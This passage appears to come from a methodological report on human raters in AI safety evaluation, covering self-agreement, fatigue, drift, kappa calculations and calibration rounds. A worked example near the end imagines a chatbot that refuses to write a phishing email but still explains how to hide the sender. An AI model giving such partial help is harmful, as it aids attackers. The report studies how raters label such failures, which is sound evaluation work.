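### Asking the same rater twice

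Re-rating means giving raters items they have already labelled, without showing them their earlier labels. The share of labels they repeat is their *intra-rater agreement*. Raters who differ from colleagues but repeat their own labels hold a stable view of some kind, while raters who contradict their own earlier labels add noise, even if they agreed with colleagues the first time.

Suppose that raters A and B disagreed on 20 transcripts and label them again two weeks later, with some undisputed transcripts mixed in so that they cannot tell which ones caused trouble. If the labels are yes/no, the average results would be roughly these:

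| Why they disagreed | Now agree | Disagree as before | Disagree the other way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips (each gets 10% of transcripts wrong at random) | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Both were guessing | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Settled difference | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Random labelling makes A and B swap sides as often as it makes them repeat a disagreement, so subtracting the number of swaps from the number of repeats gives a rough estimate of how many disagreements are stable. If A and B rated the original 20 transcripts again and disagreed as before on 11, swapped sides on three and agreed on six, about eight of the 20 disagreements would be stable.

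The interval between labelling rounds matters, because raters who remember their earlier labels may repeat them. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, first released in 2023, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics publications and found only 56 that reported intra-rater agreement. Of these, 15 did not give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others had raters relabel items in the same session. In two earlier studies that varied the interval, raters became less consistent as it grew.

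Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment with crowd workers in the United States. For each of four tasks, they chose 50 items on which earlier raters had disagreed a lot. The workers labelled the items twice, two weeks apart. Thirty people began the first task, and 16 completed both rounds of all four.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with own earlier label | Share of disagreement that is stable |
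|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Does the word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

Raters contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. The least consistent rater repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%, so the contradictions did not come from just a few careless people. In an earlier study by the same group, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), raters labelled hate speech over a comparable period and repeated an average of 74.5% of their labels, almost the same proportion.

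The last column is calculated from the two before it. If raters had no lasting differences, each would agree with a colleague as often as with their own earlier labels. Across all four tasks, they disagreed with colleagues on 33.3% of items and with themselves on 25.8%. The 7.5-point gap, which is 23% of the disagreement between raters, comes from stable differences between people. This estimate would be too high if raters remembered some of their first labels, and too low if some sincerely changed their minds in between. Raters also look less consistent on items chosen because people had disagreed about them than they would on ordinary material.

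These results are evidence against reading most disagreement as a clash of views, at least on such items. Stable differences between raters made up the largest share of disagreement on whether one sentence follows from another, and a smaller share on offensiveness. These findings don't support the common assumption that social questions divide people by their values while linguistic ones have right answers.

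*Consistency is Key* also proposes diagnosing individual items by whether raters agree with each other and whether they repeat their own labels. If they do neither, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. If they disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, the item is subjective. If they do both, it is straightforward. By this scheme, 36.5% of the items were ambiguous or difficult, 14.5% subjective and 40% straightforward. In the remaining 9%, raters agreed with each other but not with themselves, which could come from systematic errors or a shift in public attitudes.

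Abercrombie and colleagues tested the scheme and report that the experiment did not validate their theory. Two researchers with backgrounds in computational linguistics labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these labels had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. The experiment had little chance of validating the theory, because the two researchers did not reliably agree on the labels, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. Each item's self-agreement also rests on only 16 pairs of labels, so an item with a true value of 74% could easily show 63% or 85% by chance. Comparing the two kinds of agreement over a whole project is still sound, but sorting single items this way from so few repeats is risky.

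Re-rating also cannot show why a rater's view is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three raters who score how "helpful" an answer is. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third practical. Each could give the same scores two weeks later, and their disagreement would look like a settled difference of values, although a better definition might remove it. Similarly, a rater who knows no chemistry could accept the same nonsensical recipe twice, and the repeated error would look like a settled judgement.

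### Ratings that change with the wording

Repeating an item word for word tests whether raters respond consistently to the same text. Rewording it without changing its meaning is a harder test, because a considered view about harm should not depend on the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran such a test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words and had scores from the same raters. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One pair asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's output while defeating its safety systems, and one rater gave the first version 100 and the second 0.

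That rater can hardly have held a considered view that the request was both as harmful as possible and not harmful at all. Ghafouri and colleagues call many such ratings constructed preferences, judgements that people put together on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They place these between real preferences and *non-attitudes*, where someone answers only because the task requires an answer. Their example of a non-attitude comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

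The evidence is limited to three pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves decided that the prompts in each pair meant the same. One version of the reactor request mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power, so a rater with no technical knowledge might have taken the second for ordinary engineering. That inconsistency would come from a lack of expertise, which calls for different raters. However, a small follow-up survey with minor changes of wording found inconsistent scores from about 13% of raters, so the effect probably isn't confined to these pairs.

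Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone does not explain the raters' inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently, and they vary with the type of content. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a laboratory could not use these traits to screen raters when hiring.

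The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable ratings push results towards leniency. But part of the link may be arithmetical. Someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will look steadier whether or not they have thought harder. Removing inconsistent raters could then discard some considered lenient views along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the models trained on the data.

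### How benchmark developers interpret low agreement

Developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a scoring method, are divided on the same question. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026. Low agreement came up as a persistent problem, and the developers interpreted it in two ways, which the paper calls a bug and a feature.

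An industry developer with more than ten years' experience in evaluation saw disagreement as a fault to repair. He called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity" and said that even some of the most cited image-recognition benchmarks, where the right answer is easy to check, had serious reliability problems. He expected worse in subjective areas such as safety and wanted the field to work on the problem. An academic who builds mental-health benchmarks had acted on a similar belief by putting his clinical experts through many training sessions, with group discussion and several rounds of labelling, although he said that psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm.

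A developer who works on pluralism took the opposite view. She said safety "is definitely a subjective thing" and that the stereotypes that matter in a Western setting may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. She wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of perspectives instead of pushing raters towards one correct answer.

Five interviews cannot show how common either view is, and Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks. They also write that 94% of the 210 safety benchmarks surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) disclosed uncertainty about their labels. The survey's category is much broader, though. It also includes benchmarks that mention sampling variation or randomness in a model's responses, so the 94% doesn't measure how many report disagreement between raters.

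The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the developers were thinking of different kinds of disagreement. The first developer's image benchmarks have answers that anyone can check, so disagreement there comes mostly from slips and unclear categories. The pluralist's example is about what offends people in different societies, where a single verdict would leave out somebody's view. The two positions would clash over cases like the psychiatrists' scores, where trained people with defensible standards rate the same answer differently and a company has to decide whether to release the model.

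Each approach can also fail in ways its supporters may not notice. Training sessions can produce agreement that reflects only the group's own habits, as in the television study. A benchmark that records every perspective will also record mistakes and reactions to wording as perspectives, unless its developers vary the phrasing and have some raters label items twice.

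## Whether raters get worse over long sessions

In the relabelling experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, raters contradicted their earlier labels on about a quarter of the items. If people judge less carefully as they tire, they should contradict themselves more often late in a working day and agree less with each other. Researchers have looked for this in image labelling, web search, tweets and exam marking. Their results seem to conflict, largely because some researchers followed raters for hours and others for weeks or months.

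### Telling fatigue from drift, learning and harder items

*Fatigue* is a decline in a rater's performance that builds up with continuous work and goes away with rest. *Drift* is a lasting change in how a rater applies the rubric, and rest does not undo it. Exam boards worry about drift too, and *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes it as a change in how raters interpret and use the established scoring criteria. A rater has drifted if they begin the week by flagging any answer that agrees to help with a weapon and end it by flagging only answers with usable steps.

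Suppose that a rater's error rate rises from 5% in the first hour of work to 10% in the fourth. Fatigue would explain the rise, but so would drift or a run of harder transcripts. The next morning's work helps to separate them:

| Cause | First hour | Fourth hour | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Drift | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Learning | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Harder items in the afternoon | 5% | 10% | Depends on the next items |

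A drop in accuracy caused by harder items can look like fatigue if the next day's items are easier, or like drift if they are just as hard. Testers can rule out item difficulty as the cause by mixing equally hard *gold items*, whose correct labels they have settled in advance, into every hour of work.

Several of these causes usually act at once. A new rater who learns in the morning and tires in the afternoon may have the same error rate all day, which would hide both changes. Raters may forget parts of the rubric over a few weeks, so a lunch hour or a night's sleep is a better test of fatigue than a long holiday. Some declines fit neither definition. A rater bored with a project may read carelessly for weeks, even when rested, without interpreting the rubric any differently.

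### What extra errors do to kappa

The effect of tiredness on agreement is easiest to calculate when half of the transcripts contain a violation. Let two raters each mislabel a share *e* of the transcripts, making mistakes on harmless and harmful ones equally often and independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p_o = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

Each rater still labels half of the transcripts "violation", so chance agreement is 0.50. Putting both into Cohen's formula gives

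kappa = (0.5 − 2e + 2e²) ÷ 0.5 = (1 − 2e)²

| Error rate of each rater | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.36 |

If both raters' error rates rise from 5% to 10%, kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.64, even though each rater is still right 90% of the time. That drop takes kappa from above Krippendorff's 0.800 cut-off to below his lower one. If only one rater tires, kappa falls to 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8).

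When violations are rare, the same decline starts from a lower kappa. If 5% of transcripts contain a violation, kappa falls from 0.45 to 0.25 when the error rate rises from 5% to 10%.

Even a doubling of the error rate is easy to miss in a small sample. With 100 transcripts, the approximate 95% interval is 0.70 to 0.92 for a kappa of 0.81 and 0.49 to 0.79 for a kappa of 0.64. Because the intervals overlap, a laboratory that compared 100 morning transcripts with 100 afternoon ones could easily attribute the difference to chance.

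### Tired raters who agree more

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but tired raters may take the same shortcut. In safety work, the obvious shortcut is to mark a transcript "no violation" unless something shocking stands out.

Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts contain a violation, four blatant and 16 subtle. Each rested rater catches all the blatant violations and 12 of the subtle ones, though not always the same 12. Tired raters catch only the blatant ones, and neither group flags a transcript that has no violation.

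| | Rested raters | Tired raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 13 | 4 |
| Only one flags | 6 | 0 |
| Neither flags | 81 | 96 |
| Raw agreement | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Violations each rater finds | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Each tired rater makes 16 mistakes instead of four, yet kappa rises to its maximum. The reported violation rate falls from 16% to 4%, so the same model would look four times as safe with two tired raters as with two rested ones. A different agreement statistic would not show the extra mistakes, because the tired raters agree on every item.

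Gold items would expose the problem by showing that the tired raters miss most violations. Pairing each tired rater with a rested one would also expose it, because the kappa between them would be only 0.36.

People who rate search results show something like this shortcut. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), a Microsoft study, analysed labels from the company's Bing search engine. Judges rated how well each web page answered a query on a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. A session was any run of labels without a gap of more than an hour. Within a session, the average score rose by 1.09 points an hour, scores varied less from one page to the next, and judges spent less time on each page.

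Judges received pages in random order from those available at the time, so later pages should not have been better than earlier ones. Bing's judges also had little reason to rush. They had studied tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, auditors checked their work, and Microsoft paid them by the hour. Thomas and colleagues conclude that a tired judge probably finds it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check it thoroughly. They acknowledge that the rating screen may instead have made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

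The effect is small compared with the 25 points between neighbouring steps on the scale. But over four hours it adds up to more than four points, and two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. If the judges scored one version early in their sessions and the other late, fatigue alone could make one look better.

The time of day may account for some of the rise. The same judges gave scores almost two points above average at two in the afternoon and much lower ones between two and six in the morning, so a session that starts after breakfast moves toward the hours when scores are high. Judges who worked deep into the night were harsher, while those who had worked for a long stretch were milder, which suggests that tired people don't always become lenient. These figures don't show which way a safety rater would lean, and one who fears missing a dangerous answer might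 start flagging everything.

### Hours without a break

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) measures errors more directly than the Bing figures, which don't show how often judges were wrong. It uses about 1.04 million answers from 94 people on a professional labelling platform. Over six days in January 2023, these workers looked at objects cropped from street scenes filmed from cars and answered questions such as "Is the object in the crop a human being?" with yes, no or "can't solve". Between five and twelve people answered each question.

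The researchers treated the majority answer as correct and counted every other answer, including "can't solve", as a disagreement. They modelled how the odds of disagreeing (the chance of disagreeing divided by the chance of agreeing) changed with the time since the worker's last break of at least ten minutes. The model allowed for the day, the type of question, how ambiguous the image was and how good the worker was.

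In the revised version of the paper, the odds ratio is 0.542 for hours of continuous work and 1.212 for the square of the hours. After *t* hours, then, the odds of disagreeing are the starting odds multiplied by 0.542^t × 1.212^(t²). Early on the first factor dominates and disagreement falls. Later the squared term takes over and disagreement rises. The low point comes after about 1.6 hours, and the worker is back at the starting level after about 3.2. For a worker who begins with a 5% chance of disagreeing, the model gives:

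| Hours without a break | Odds relative to the start | Chance of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 3.3% |
| 1.6 | 0.61 | 3.1% |
| 3.2 | about 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1.87 | 9.0% |

The fall probably comes from workers warming up. If workers retain their learning overnight, it can explain only a small part of the fall, because session time is counted from zero again after each ten-minute break.

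The evidence for the rise, which looks like fatigue, is thinner. In the part of the data that the researchers used to test their cost-saving method, half of the sessions lasted 41 minutes or less, so most ended well before the low point. The shape of the curve also comes partly from the model, because a quadratic curve that falls has to turn upwards somewhere, even if workers' chance of disagreeing actually levelled off. Extended to five hours, the curve would put that chance at 23% for a worker who began at 5%, which is hard to believe.

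The timing also depends on what counts as a break. Liao and colleagues repeated a simpler version of the analysis, without adjusting for image and worker, restarting the clock after a break of one, ten, 30 or 60 minutes. The U shape appeared each time, but the low point moved from about 1.1 hours for the shortest break to 2.3 for the longest. With the 60-minute rule, the odds fell by only 8% at the low point, compared with 45% with the ten-minute rule. One explanation is that short pauses undo much of the effect of continuous work, so an analysis that ignores them mixes rested and tired hours.

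A second dataset did not confirm the pattern. Over two days in July 2024, eighteen workers gave about 176,000 answers to the question of whether an object was a pedestrian. Disagreement rose with continuous work when the analysis ignored differences between workers. When it allowed for those differences, the odds ratios were 0.981 and 1.011, and neither was statistically significant. The apparent rise may therefore have occurred because workers who disagreed more often in general also took fewer breaks. With only 18 workers and 94% of the answers "yes", the analysis could also have missed a real effect of modest size.

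Even on the first dataset, working time mattered much less than differences between workers and between images. Adding working time to the model raised its McFadden's pseudo-R², a standard measure of fit, from 0.091 to 0.097. Accounting for differences between workers then raised it to 0.167, and also accounting for differences between images raised it to 0.220.

Comparing answers with the majority can identify one tired worker among rested ones, but it can also hide fatigue that affects a group. If several workers took the same shortcut late in the day, their answer could become the majority, and a careful colleague would be the one who disagreed.

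### Shift lengths in exam marking

Workers in these datasets largely chose their own hours, and people who choose to work for four hours may differ from people who stop after one. To separate the effect of long hours from differences between workers, researchers have to assign the hours. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, assigned hours to raters of the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study in English.

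The researchers compared 72 raters under four schedules that varied the length of the shift (total scoring time in a day) and of the session (time spent scoring without stopping). The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers to four speaking tasks. Of these, 5,446 already had "true" scores, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency. These answers work as gold items. Because their scores were set beforehand, tired raters cannot change them, as they could a majority vote.

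On average, raters who worked shorter shifts or sessions were more productive, accurate and consistent than those who worked longer ones. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions. This supports fatigue, rather than drift or harder items, as the explanation for worse ratings in long sessions, since raters who stopped more often did better at the same kind of work.

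Ling and colleagues also describe the overall accuracy of TOEFL speaking scores as high. The schedule affected raters who were already doing well, so the study is poor evidence for a sharp drop in accuracy in the fifth or sixth hour. With 72 raters spread over four schedules, a few unusually good or bad ones could also move a group's average. That matters because raters on the labelling platform differed so much from one another.

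The two-hour sessions and the 1.6-hour low point in the driving images are probably similar only by coincidence, so they are weak evidence that raters can work well for about two hours. The low point moved by more than an hour when the definition of a break changed, and listening to a learner speak is a very different task from deciding in a second whether a blurred figure is on a bicycle.

### Weeks and months

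The best-known evidence against fatigue covers a much longer period. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million pieces of work done over three to nine months on the crowd-work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' answers. The researchers expected quality to fall, and concentrated on people who had completed at least 100 batches of one task.

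| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Of the three tasks, checking answers is the closest to a rater's job, and average accuracy on it rose slightly. A check counted as accurate if it agreed with the majority of three votes, one of which was the worker's own. Work on the two writing tasks counted as accurate if most of the people who checked it judged it correct. To test that standard, the researchers sent 15,000 descriptions and answers out for a new vote six months later, and the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time. So the checkers did not drift noticeably as a group.

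The workers also got faster, taking 4.5 seconds to check an answer at first and under 3.4 seconds later. At Bing, Thomas and colleagues took a similar speedup as a sign of falling effort, because scores were converging at the same time. Here accuracy held steady, so practice is the more likely cause. A manager therefore can't learn much from speed without another measure of quality.

These results don't show whether workers tire within a day. Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of each worker's whole career on the task, so each tenth of a career includes both fresh and tired hours. If a worker's error rate climbed from 5% to 10% every day and recovered every night, the average for each tenth would stay at about 7.5%, and accuracy would look flat despite the daily fatigue.

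The analysis also covers only people who stayed for at least 100 batches, and Hata and colleagues suggest that workers may stop or take a break whenever they feel tired. Their follow-up experiment shows how strong this self-selection can be. They gave 1,134 new workers batches of 58 yes/no checks, including three attention checks with known answers, and rejected work from anyone whose recent accuracy on the attention checks fell below a threshold. In one group, the threshold was 96% and workers could see their score. Of the 267 people who completed work in that group, 200 stopped after falling below the threshold. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, whatever the threshold, because people tended to leave rather than change how carefully they worked. Salaried safety raters with a quota of transcripts can't leave so easily, so their accuracy could fall where a crowd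 worker's would not.

Raters can also put in less effort without becoming less accurate. Some of the workers who described images began writing phrases so generic that they would fit almost any picture. Each phrase was true, so their accuracy stayed high. By the researchers' measure, about 7% of the workers who described images did this, as did about 2% of those who wrote questions. Similarly, a safety rater might paste the same vague reason under every label. Even if the labels were right, nobody could use the reasons to find out why a disputed transcript was labeled as it was.

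Differences between workers were large and stable enough that early accuracy predicted later accuracy. A worker's average accuracy on the first five batches of questions and answers was within 3.4 percentage points, on average, of their accuracy in the last tenth of their career. Predicting the group's average for every worker was off by 6.9 points.

### When agreement falls over a project

The three students who labelled Setswana tweets for Abdulmumin and colleagues agreed less with each other over the weeks. Randolph's kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means that pairs of raters agreed on about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. Over half of the fall in kappa came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64).

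The tool recorded the time of every label, which allowed the researchers to look for causes. They found no link between agreement and either the length of the tweets or doubts about whether a tweet was in Setswana. Speed did not explain the fall either. The raters sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and had stopped getting faster by the time agreement fell sharply.

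Two patterns did go along with the fall. Raters gave the same label several times in a row more often in the later batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues call autopilot. The average run rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three raters. And agreement was highest on tweets that all three raters happened to label at nearly the same time:

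| Time between the first and last rater's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues treat the time between different raters' labels as the strongest predictor of agreement. They suggest that people who label at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly, and they recommend that projects have raters work through each batch within a fixed period.

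The time gap, the batch and the university calendar all changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. The raters finished each tweet less than a day apart on average in the first two batches, and more than 20 days apart in the seventh. The 2,148 tweets with the longest gaps would fill more than four batches, so most of them must come from the later part of the project. The fifth batch fell at the end of the first quarter, when tests and deadlines pile up, and the seventh ran into the preparations for the end of the semester. The kappa of 0.65 for tweets labelled over a day apart may therefore mostly reflect agreement in the late batches. Others could test this by comparing short and long gaps within a single batch, because the researchers released the timestamps.

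The middle of the table does not fit the explanation well either. Kappa was 0.80 both for raters who labelled a tweet ten minutes apart and for raters who labelled it ten hours apart. If a shared state of mind mattered and faded over time, the first group should have agreed more.

Abdulmumin and colleagues regard the line between negative and neutral tweets as ambiguous, so agreement of 0.98 would be surprising from three people who never conferred. The researchers write that the students worked independently and could not see each other's labels. But all three reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they must often have been going through the same list at the same time, perhaps in the same room, where they could have talked. If they did confer, the early batches make the raters look more consistent than they were, and part of the later fall brought agreement down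 to what independent labelling would produce.

Longer runs of one label are, by themselves, weak evidence that a rater has stopped reading carefully. When labels come in random order, the average run is 1 ÷ (1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. About 42% of tweets in the whole dataset were neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, so a careful rater would average about 1.6. If a batch were 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, a careful rater would average 1.85. Runs can therefore lengthen because one topic dominated a week's tweets, or because a rater came to favour one label, whether or not they were reading less carefully. For red-team transcripts, the average run is nearly useless unless it is compared with the average expected from the label shares. If 5% of transcripts contain a violation, a perfect rater would average more than ten.

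Fatigue in the strict sense fits these data poorly. The students took more and longer rests in the later batches, which should have eased fatigue, but agreement kept falling. The remaining explanations are drift, boredom and pressure from other work. The paper describes the confusions in two ways that suggest different causes. One passage describes the disputes between "negative" and "neutral" growing in the later batches, as they would if the raters had drifted apart on where that line lies. Another describes more confusion between all pairs of labels, which sounds like general inattention. Giving the raters their early tweets again would have helped to distinguish drift from inattention, but nobody did this. A rater who had drifted would label the tweets differently in a consistent direction, while an inattentive one would make scattered mistakes. Abdulmumin and colleagues expect that the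 same tweets would get much higher agreement under a better schedule, but they have not tested this prediction either.

### Long AI transcripts

The tasks in these studies were all much shorter than reading a long transcript of a conversation with an AI system or of an agent's work. Workers took about one second to answer a question about a driving image, three to five seconds to check an answer and, after training, well under 20 seconds to label a typical tweet. The raters in *Inter-Agent Influence* needed 10 to 40 minutes for one transcript. In a 41-minute session, a worker on the driving images could answer about 2,700 questions, while a transcript rater might finish one transcript and start a second.

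Reading long transcripts could be less tiring than repeating the same click thousands of times, because it is less monotonous. It could also be more tiring, because the rater has to remember what an agent claimed on one page to compare it with a log many pages later. Raters may also tire within a single transcript, which is hardly possible in a short task. If they read the opening carefully and skim the rest, they will miss violations near the end more often than those near the beginning. Two raters who skim in the same way will agree that nothing happened, as the tired raters did in the example with the subtle violations.

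A laboratory could test this with gold transcripts. Each rater would read some in the first hour of work, some in the fourth and some the next morning, in random order so that hard transcripts don't cluster at one time of day. The main obstacle is the amount of reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% at the 5% significance level, the laboratory would need about 430 transcripts read in the first hour and 430 in the fourth. At 20 minutes each, that is almost 290 hours of reading, not counting the transcripts read the next morning. Using the same raters in both conditions would reduce the number somewhat.

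It would be easier to record when each label arrives and plot errors on gold items against hours worked. This plot would have the same weakness as the pedestrian data, where disagreement seemed to rise with long stretches of work until the researchers controlled for which workers did the long stretches.

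## What calibration sessions do and do not fix

Rest can undo fatigue, but it does not help when two raters interpret the rubric differently. The usual remedy for that is a *calibration session*, in which raters meet to compare the labels they separately gave the same items and agree on how to apply the rubric. These sessions work best on disagreements that a written rule can resolve. They help much less with careless reading, missing expertise or lasting differences of opinion. Raters who agree after a session may also have agreed on a poor rule.

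### The steps of a calibration round

A full round has six steps:

1. The project's leader drafts the rubric.
2. All raters label the same sample of items separately and write down their reasons.
3. The leader calculates agreement for each label.
4. The raters discuss the items on which they split.
5. The leader rewrites the rubric to cover those items.
6. The raters label fresh items, again separately, and the leader recalculates agreement.

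The leader can find some gaps in the draft before any rater sees it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, recommends checking the draft against a list of eight common weaknesses, first by hand and then with a language model. Without this check, experts spend calibration time discovering that the instructions were unclear.

Written reasons show whether two raters disagreed because they read the rubric differently or because one of them missed a line. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, had nine full-time raters judge whether a source document supported an AI-written text. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, the raters justified every rating, and the researchers used these reasons to find common mistakes and improve the instructions. But rating a conversational answer took 375 seconds on average in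 the pilot, compared with 137 seconds at the start of the main work, when raters no longer had to write reasons. Most projects probably have time for written reasons only on calibration items.

Step 3 looks at each label separately so that the raters can spend the meeting on the one they disagree about most.

When agreement is low, a project can retrain its raters or improve its guidelines. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes improving the guidelines as preferable. Unlike a discussion, better guidelines also help raters who join later. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two people who had taught English labelled learners' mistakes in three batches and updated the guidelines after each discussion. Their agreement rose most on which words a comment should highlight, after a major rewrite of that part of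 the guidelines.

Checking whether a calibration session worked requires new items, because raters remember what the group decided about the old ones. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) compared seven raters' labels with those of three experts before and after a workshop. The raters appear to have labelled the same items both times, so memory could account for part of any improvement.

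### Pass marks and gold items

Many projects require raters to reach a pass mark before they start the main work. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, raters read the guidelines, study three solved examples for each risk category, label a pilot set of 15 or 30 items and discuss their disagreements. Only those who match at least 80% of the gold labels continue to the main work.

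A test of 30 items is a rough filter. A rater who would match 70% of gold labels in the long run has a 16% chance of getting 24 or more right, and one who would match 85% has a 15% chance of failing. The 30 items cover 11 categories of risk, an average of fewer than three items each, so a rater could misunderstand two whole categories and still pass.

A single pass mark is especially weak when violations are rare. If six of the 30 items contain a violation, a rater who flags nothing matches 80% of the gold labels. A laboratory can catch such a rater by setting separate pass marks, such as five of the six violations and 20 of the 24 harmless items.

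A test can also train raters. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to deluded or distressed users, raters labelled solved examples and saw the correct answer with a written explanation after each one. A laboratory that does this needs different items to decide which raters pass.

Gold items mixed into the main work show whether raters keep to the standard. If a laboratory reviews any rater who gets three or more of the last 20 gold items wrong, it will catch a rater whose error rate has risen to 20% about 79% of the time, and wrongly flag a rater with a 5% error rate about 8% of the time. The gold items must include enough violations, because raters who have started to miss violations would otherwise still score well.

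The leader should repeat the calibration round whenever the rubric changes, and either relabel the earlier items or report them separately. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of the chatbot Llama 2, raters labelled part of the data before the guidelines were written, so the earliest labels did not follow the final rules. The leader should also hold a new round for each new AI system, because it may produce borderline answers that the rubric does not cover.

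### A partial refusal

Raters often disagree about answers that refuse only part of a request. In the Llama 2 study, they disagreed 93 times about whether one version of the model had partly answered or failed to answer, the most common kind of dispute the researchers counted.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a phishing email and explain how to hide the sender. The chatbot refuses to write the email but explains how to hide the sender. Rater A labels this a failure because the answer helps an attacker, while rater B passes it because the chatbot refused to write the email.

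A and B label 100 answers, of which 20 are partial refusals. They disagree on 16 of the partial refusals and on four other answers. In the meeting, they find they have been answering different questions, and the leader adds a rule: "Judge what the answer contains. If any part would help with the harmful request, label it a failure, even if the model refused another part or added a warning." They then label 100 new answers with the same mix.

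| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 24 | 33 |
| Only A flags | 18 | 4 |
| Only B flags | 2 | 4 |
| Neither flags | 56 | 59 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Failure rate according to A | 42% | 37% |
| Failure rate according to B | 26% | 37% |

Kappa rises from 0.57 to 0.83, and the two raters now report the same failure rate. They still disagree on four partial refusals because the rule does not say how useful the advice has to be, and on four other answers because one of them misread the answer. More discussion might settle the partial refusals, but it would not prevent the misreadings.

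The rule follows *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which treats refusal as an intermediate signal and assesses the content separately. The paper notes that an answer can open with a refusal and still include material that advances the harmful goal, and that a cooperative answer can be too vague to help anyone.

Another reasonable rule would produce a different failure rate. Under the rater instructions in *WildGuard* (2024), a set of tools for moderating AI conversations, an answer is a refusal if the model helps with some parts of a request and declines others, but not if it first refuses and then complies. Suppose that the laboratory passed every answer that meets this definition, and that all 20 partial refusals did. A and B would then pass all 20 and still split on the four misread answers. They would report a failure rate of 24%, with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement is higher under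 this rule mainly because it is easier to apply, but the rule would hide every case in which the chatbot helped the attacker with part of the request, so the laboratory can't choose between the rules by comparing kappas.

### What training has achieved in practice

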